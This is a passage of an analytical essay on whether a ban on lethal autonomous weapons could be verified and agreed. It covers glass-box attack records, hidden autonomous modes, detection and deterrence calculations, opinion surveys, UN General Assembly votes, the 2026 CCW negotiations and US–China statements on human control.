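Gubrud and Altmann would make states register every remotely operated weapon, but a state that meant to cheat could leave some out, and those might never carry a glass box. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that early nuclear inspections concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, but that each of those weapons programmes either came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Hidden drones would give less warning than a nuclear programme, because a factory can make them openly as remotely controlled weapons. Even honest registration would be a huge task for armies that field millions of drones. Altmann thinks the boxes would cost little compared with the weapons, which is more plausible for large drones than for the cheapest ones.

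Jamming would make it harder to tell permitted attacks from violations. If an operator chose a target just before the radio link failed, the drone could finish the attack without receiving the console's code, and a permitted attack would look like a violation. A state that had used an autonomous mode could also blame jamming for its missing codes. Altmann suggests that a drone that destroys itself in the attack should send its data back just beforehand, but this also needs a working link. In a war like the one in Ukraine, inspectors might have incomplete records for a large share of attacks.

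The records would also show that a person pressed a button, but not whether that person had thought about the decision. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, and might require operators to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to fire. Time stamps could expose an operator who approved a target every two seconds, but not one who waited ten seconds each time and then approved every target.

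The text that the CCW's experts were negotiating in 2026 has the same difficulty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the text's paragraph on human control called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether the law is being followed. Inspectors could confirm that a chain of command existed, but it would be much harder to confirm that anyone in it had made the assessment. The ICRC (2026) points to another paragraph, which requires traceability. That requirement might give states a legal reason to keep records like those in the glass-box scheme.

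The scheme examines attacks that have already happened, so its most serious gap is that a state could save an autonomous mode for a major war with another great power. The state could obey the ban in every small conflict, pass every inspection, and keep the forbidden software on a secure server until then.

Gubrud and Altmann saw this danger in 2013 but argued that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in fully autonomous operation, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud added that national intelligence should be enough to reveal any forbidden activity big enough to be a strategic threat.

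The argument that testing would expose a violation is most convincing for swarms that fight other swarms, since developers would need to see how hundreds of machines behave together. But satellite images of such an exercise would not show whether people were approving the shots. Developers could also test most of the functions legally, because a treaty that permitted semi-autonomous weapons would let them find, track and rank targets. Only firing without human approval would remain untested, which offers some protection because commanders have good reason to distrust a mode that nobody has tried.

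Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures sufficient for a ban on weapons that attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that strategic threats might need stronger ones. Their scheme therefore addresses the fear of mass killing, at least by states that join the treaty, better than the fear of nuclear war.

They would also exempt supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, as Gubrud did again in 2015, if these protect a place or vehicle with people in it and never attack people. If there was time for a human decision, the system would have to wait for one until it could no longer safely hold fire. Glass boxes would record these engagements too, so inspectors could check whether the system had fired earlier than necessary.

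### Later proposals

Some later proposals use signs of autonomy that do not depend on a state's own records. Altmann suggests that inspectors investigate reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Kallenborn also suggests examining crashed drones. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably acted autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably lacked autonomous capabilities. He admits that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that a large group of drones flying preset routes can look like an autonomous swarm.

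Mittelsteadt proposes ways to make inspections of the weapons themselves less intrusive. Inspectors would see only the part of the software that releases weapons, and would trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a part they were not allowed to see, they would assume AI might be giving it. They could then store a hash of the approved code and check the code against it at the next visit. He also suggests measuring the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run, to detect changes between visits. Many existing weapons would need redesigning before any of this could work.

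His simplest idea is to look for AI chips, but he recommends this only as a first check because ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. The check would probably also miss the Harpy, a drone that was choosing its own targets long before such chips were common.

Other researchers want the hardware to enforce the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that governs what an AI chip may do. In principle, a drone's owner could use such a processor to prove to a rival that the drone needs a human in the loop. Aarne and Petrie call the idea speculative, mainly because the owner might replace the chip when war broke out. An earlier paper in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls preventing this "a very difficult problem".

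*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each military system be registered and that, for some kinds of attack, it use force only after separate electronic checks, one for each designated officer, have all allowed it. But the design applies the commander's judgement "at the speed of the system", which seems to mean software would apply rules the commander had approved earlier. Gubrud would probably not count that as a human decision. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

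*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests avoiding the software problem by basing limits on features that inspectors can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. Such a broad ban would be the easiest rule to check, but armies would have to give up weapons they now depend on.

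States could also start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that, as a confidence-building measure, a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm on request that a state has not altered its recordings. There is some interest in such records. The final report of a 2026 conference on military AI recommended that armed forces document their decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

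### Detection and the gain from cheating

A system of checks does not have to catch every violation, so long as the risk of being caught deters cheating. How well the glass-box scheme would deter cheating depends partly on who chooses the attacks to examine. If inspectors acted only on complaints, they might never act. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to demand inspections of each other, but none had done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Gubrud and Altmann both favour adding random checks.

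Suppose inspectors check 1% of attacks at random and recognise every violation they check. A state that makes a single forbidden attack has a 1% chance of exposure. After 100 forbidden attacks the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 300 it is about 95%. Random checks would therefore catch an army that routinely let its drones choose their own targets, but not one that had yet to use its drones' autonomous mode.

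A state could also gain more from a hidden force that might win a major war than from a single forbidden attack in a small one. If *d* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss if a rival finds out, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. The table uses invented values, with *G* set at 1 for the single attack and 20 for the hidden force, and *L* set at 4 for both.

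| Chance of detection | Expected gain, single attack | Expected gain, hidden force |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 15.2 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 8 |
| 90% | −3.5 | −1.6 |

With these values, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter the single attack, but the hidden force remains attractive until that chance exceeds 83%.

Detection also has to come in time. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, held that effective verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to stop the violator from benefiting. A record that proves a violation months later can meet this test for an isolated attack, because other states can still impose sanctions, but not if the hidden force has already won the war.

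Aarne and Petrie use a model of a race to develop advanced AI to show how much the speed of detecting cheating matters. They set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1. Let *U* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins. Neither side gains by cheating if *U*(1 − *p*)*w* is less than 1. With their example values of 1.5 for *U* and 0.1 for *p*, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 0.74. Quick detection lets the rival respond almost at once, which keeps *w* close to 0.5. But if winning were worth 3, *w* would have to be below 0.37, and even immediate detection would not be enough. A lead in drones would probably be worth less than a lead in advanced AI, so a ban on autonomous weapons might be easier to sustain.

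Hidden preparation matters more to the survival argument than isolated violations. A drone that picks its own target in a small war would break the ban, but it is unlikely to draw nuclear powers into fighting each other. A secret ability to switch a whole force to autonomous operation could restart the arms race even if nobody used it. Altmann points out that states that meant to comply would be tempted to keep weapons secretly if they feared others were doing so.

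A ban would do some good even if both sides had such a switch. While it was off, a false alarm could not make their weapons fire at each other without a human order. The danger would come in a crisis, when each side might want to turn its switch on first, as the powers of 1914 hurried to mobilise. Inspectors who collected codes every few months would not notice this. Continuous monitoring might, but *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* warns that it could make things worse, because a routine software update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and lead other states to assume a violation.

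More monitoring also gives away more secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a cycle in agreements on AI. States restrict access because they fear spying, the remaining doubt leads their rivals to demand more access, and the demand increases the fear of spying. The glass-box scheme limits this problem by leaving the records with the state, but for the same reason it reveals little about weapons that have not fired. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, analyzes 31 arms control agreements and finds that the strongest checks were mostly in treaties between Washington and Moscow, while agreements among many countries had weaker ones even for equally dangerous weapons. The deeper inspections needed to detect a hidden autonomous mode may therefore be more realistic between two or three nuclear powers than in a worldwide treaty.

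How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban and later that year signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could make a similar bargain by requiring a human order for every attack and leaving the detection of hidden software to each country's intelligence services.

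## What the public and governments have said they want

Gubrud expected that states could maintain a limit on autonomous weapons because most people dislike the idea of machines deciding to kill. Surveys can test how common and how firm that dislike is. How governments vote and negotiate is better evidence of what they will accept, and some of the most important governments do not answer to voters.

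### Public opinion

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. About 55% opposed it, most of them strongly, while 26% favoured it and 18% were unsure. The new campaign for a ban had the support of 53%. These results fit Gubrud's premise well.

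But Carpenter's respondents judged the weapons in isolation. In 2016 Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments in which Americans read different information before giving their opinion. They were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Some of the opposition therefore depends on the circumstances, and opponents would have lost their majority in Carpenter's poll if one in ten of them had changed sides.

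People who accept autonomous weapons only because an enemy has them might be glad to see both sides give them up, so their view weakens the case for a mutual ban less than the case for giving up the weapons alone. But a report that the enemy was cheating would weaken support for the ban just when it was under most strain. People would still want to protect troops whatever the enemy did, but remotely piloted drones could meet that wish under a ban.

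*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine places: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" (1) to "completely appropriate" (7). Three were not lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, and two involved suggesting targets or attack options. The sixth was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

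The sixth use, autonomous killing, was the least popular in all nine places, including China and the United States. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so most of these publics did not, on average, reject it. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI was between countries, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes rival publics could agree on limits.

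The survey also measured moral opposition, for example by asking people how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly with such statements were less likely to approve of the autonomous system, but their views on military AI as a whole hardly differed from those of other respondents. Belief that AI benefits society predicted approval of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral opposition predicted disapproval.

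In one survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more likely to approve of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may fear AI because it is powerful, and so believe their own country needs it. The survey alone cannot confirm this explanation. If it is right, warnings about the dangers of autonomous weapons could increase support for building them.

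The wording may have made the sixth use look more acceptable, because it described a defence system that attacks "enemy units". Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. The survey did not ask about a treaty, and someone might think it appropriate for their army to have such a system today and still prefer that no army had one. Ipsos did not survey Russia, Israel, India, Turkey or Ukraine, where opinion may differ.

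On this evidence, Gubrud was right about where people would draw a line but too confident about how firmly they would defend it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has taken up the subject every year since. The table shows how the full Assembly voted.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
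|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

India, Belarus and Mali joined Russia in voting against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI weapons, according to Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023). In 2024 India abstained instead. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained that year, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Poland and the Baltic states decided the following year to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, so their caution about limits on a new weapon is not surprising. Of these six countries, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

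In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a further resolution with 163 votes in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five countries that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The committee's comparable vote a year earlier was 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

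Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has not fallen, although they now ask for more. The 2024 resolution arranged two days of informal consultations in New York. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called for negotiations.

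The resolutions also show that states now use the survival argument in official texts. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), states expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", miscalculation, and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". They kept almost the same words in 2025. The passage is close to what Gubrud wrote in 2016. However, it is in the preamble, which gives the reasons for a resolution and does not require states to do anything. The preamble also says that new technologies could help protect civilians.

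A vote in favour is weak evidence that a government would accept a ban, because the resolutions are not binding. The United States voted for the first two while its own policy permitted autonomous weapons. Its move to opposition in 2025 followed a change of president as well as a stronger text. The United States and Russia also opposed a more general resolution on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

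A vote against a resolution can also be misleading, because a government may support its aim but object to other parts of it, or to the UN General Assembly telling it what to do. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Britain and France among the nine, although all three have promised not to give key nuclear decisions to AI.

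The survival argument depends more on which states are outside the majority than on how large the majority is. Four of the nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea) voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Even if the more than 160 governments in the majority kept every promise they made, the three largest nuclear powers would still be free to pursue an arms race.

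### From elements to a two-year mandate

Governments that want binding rules have mostly tried to get them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The convention has not produced new limits on a weapon since the landmine rules of 1996.

In November 2023 CCW members gave their expert group up to 20 days of meetings over two years to draft "elements of an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes the condition that they do so "without prejudging its nature". This kept the reluctant powers in the talks, because the experts could discuss what the rules should contain and postpone the hardest question, which was whether the rules would be binding.

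The group reached agreement on 5 September 2026, after dropping the draft's reference to design and development. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement was the closest the draft came to Gubrud's line. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the director of Stop Killer Robots accuses the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement.

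The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement and hoped to finish them within a year.

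Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, which delayed the start of the discussions. According to RBC-Ukraine's account of a Guardian report, diplomats said the Russian delegation deliberately prolonged the discussions and did not act in good faith. The United States proposed spending five years on nonbinding guidelines, although the same diplomats said it was looking for a statement everyone could accept. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate an entire treaty in 15 months.

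The conference reached a compromise that gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the option of a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". Campaigners saw the compromise mostly as a delay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark complains that states have settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

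Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is the first to require the experts to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

The outcome also bears on Gubrud's claim that a simple ban would be easier to agree on than a complicated set of rules. In September all the members accepted a detailed text on definitions and limits, but in November they could not agree on the simple question of whether the rules should be binding. The reluctant governments did not want to give up their freedom to act, and this was a bigger obstacle than complexity.

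### What each side is asking for

Few participants in these negotiations still advocate Gubrud's full ban. Groups that say "ban" usually mean a two-tier treaty, as Human Rights Watch did in December 2024 when it called for a treaty to ban killer robots.

| Participant | What it wants | Main reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Holy See | Binding rules soon and a ban on use | Morality, with explicit warnings about an arms race and survival |
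| ICRC | Binding two-tier treaty | Morality and humanitarian law |
| Stop Killer Robots | Binding two-tier treaty | Morality, humanitarian law and human rights |
| The seven states | Immediate talks on binding rules | Human control and accountability |
| China | Ban on a very narrow class | Humanitarian concerns and strategic stability |
| United States | Non-binding guidance | Existing law and flexibility |
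| Russia | Existing law | No convincing need for new rules |

Some other countries with advanced militaries are close to the American position. RBC-Ukraine lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, though accounts of the talks differ on the last three. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough.

In 2018 China said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. This made it sound more ambitious than the United States, but the proposal covered only use, so China could have continued to develop the weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China limited the "unacceptable" weapons to those that are lethal, operate without human control for their whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon must have all five features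 to count, and no army would have much use for one that did. The Harpy would not count because it does not learn, and neither would a submarine-hunting swarm that its owners could recall.

At the Review Conference, China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China's position there is a more favourable sign than its abstentions, but it may have risked little by taking it, because Russia's opposition made a binding mandate unlikely anyway. China would show real support by accepting a definition that covered weapons it is building.

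### Who uses the survival argument

The ICRC, the most influential humanitarian voice in the talks, argues mainly from ethics and the laws of war. In August 2026 it joined the United Nations in calling for urgent rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that better technology could not fix the ethical problem and that commanders remain accountable for their attacks.

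The ICRC's wish to prohibit unpredictable weapons overlaps with Gubrud's concern. A weapon that its owners cannot predict could hit civilians or start an unintended battle, and a ban would help prevent both. But the ICRC's test is whether people can foresee a weapon's effects on those it might hit. A swarm could pass that test and still react badly to an enemy swarm that its designers never saw.

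According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative argued in 2023 that an algorithm may be able to determine what is legal but never what is ethical. This moral argument is close to Gubrud's principle of human control. If it is right, greater accuracy would not justify removing the human decision. Like the ICRC's red line, it is an argument against machines killing people, and it gives no particular reason to stop uncrewed vessels from sinking each other.

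The Holy See combines the moral and survival arguments more explicitly than most. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and called for a ban on using autonomous weapons. In *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 document on AI, two Vatican departments warned that the weapons could set off a destabilising arms race and cited researchers' fear that such technology might threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. Pope Leo XIV has supported the call for binding rules within a year.

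Pakistan is unusual among nuclear powers in having asked for a ban. It did so in 2013, before any other government, partly on the grounds that the weapons would lower the threshold for going to war. Its rival India opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India, so a ban would serve its interests as well as its stated principles. China used similar language about stability in a 2021 position paper on military AI, warning against seeking absolute military advantage and undermining the strategic balance.

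The Future of Life Institute's concern is closer to Stuart Russell's fear of mass killing than to the fear of a war between great powers. After the Review Conference, the institute's Max Tegmark complained that autonomous weapons "enable atrocities".

Governments emphasize humanitarian law partly because they discuss autonomous weapons at the CCW. The CCW deals with cruel and indiscriminate weapons, so delegates argue about civilians, targets and accountability. The danger that two navies' drones might start a war does not fit easily into that framework.

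### Washington and Beijing on human control

The United States and China are the countries whose forces are most likely to confront each other in Gubrud's scenario. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement included no means of verification and did not cover conventional weapons.

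Donald Trump and Xi discussed a wider principle when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same month as the Review Conference. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

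If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it goes well beyond the one reached in Lima, because it covers conventional weapons. But "involved" could describe a person in the loop, a person on the loop, or someone who activated the weapon the day before. Gubrud would accept only the first. In Geneva, American diplomats cited the leaders' discussion of human control over autonomous weapons but still declined to support a binding treaty. The two governments therefore seem willing to endorse human control in public but not yet to specify what it would prohibit them from doing.

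On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW could meet the same response.
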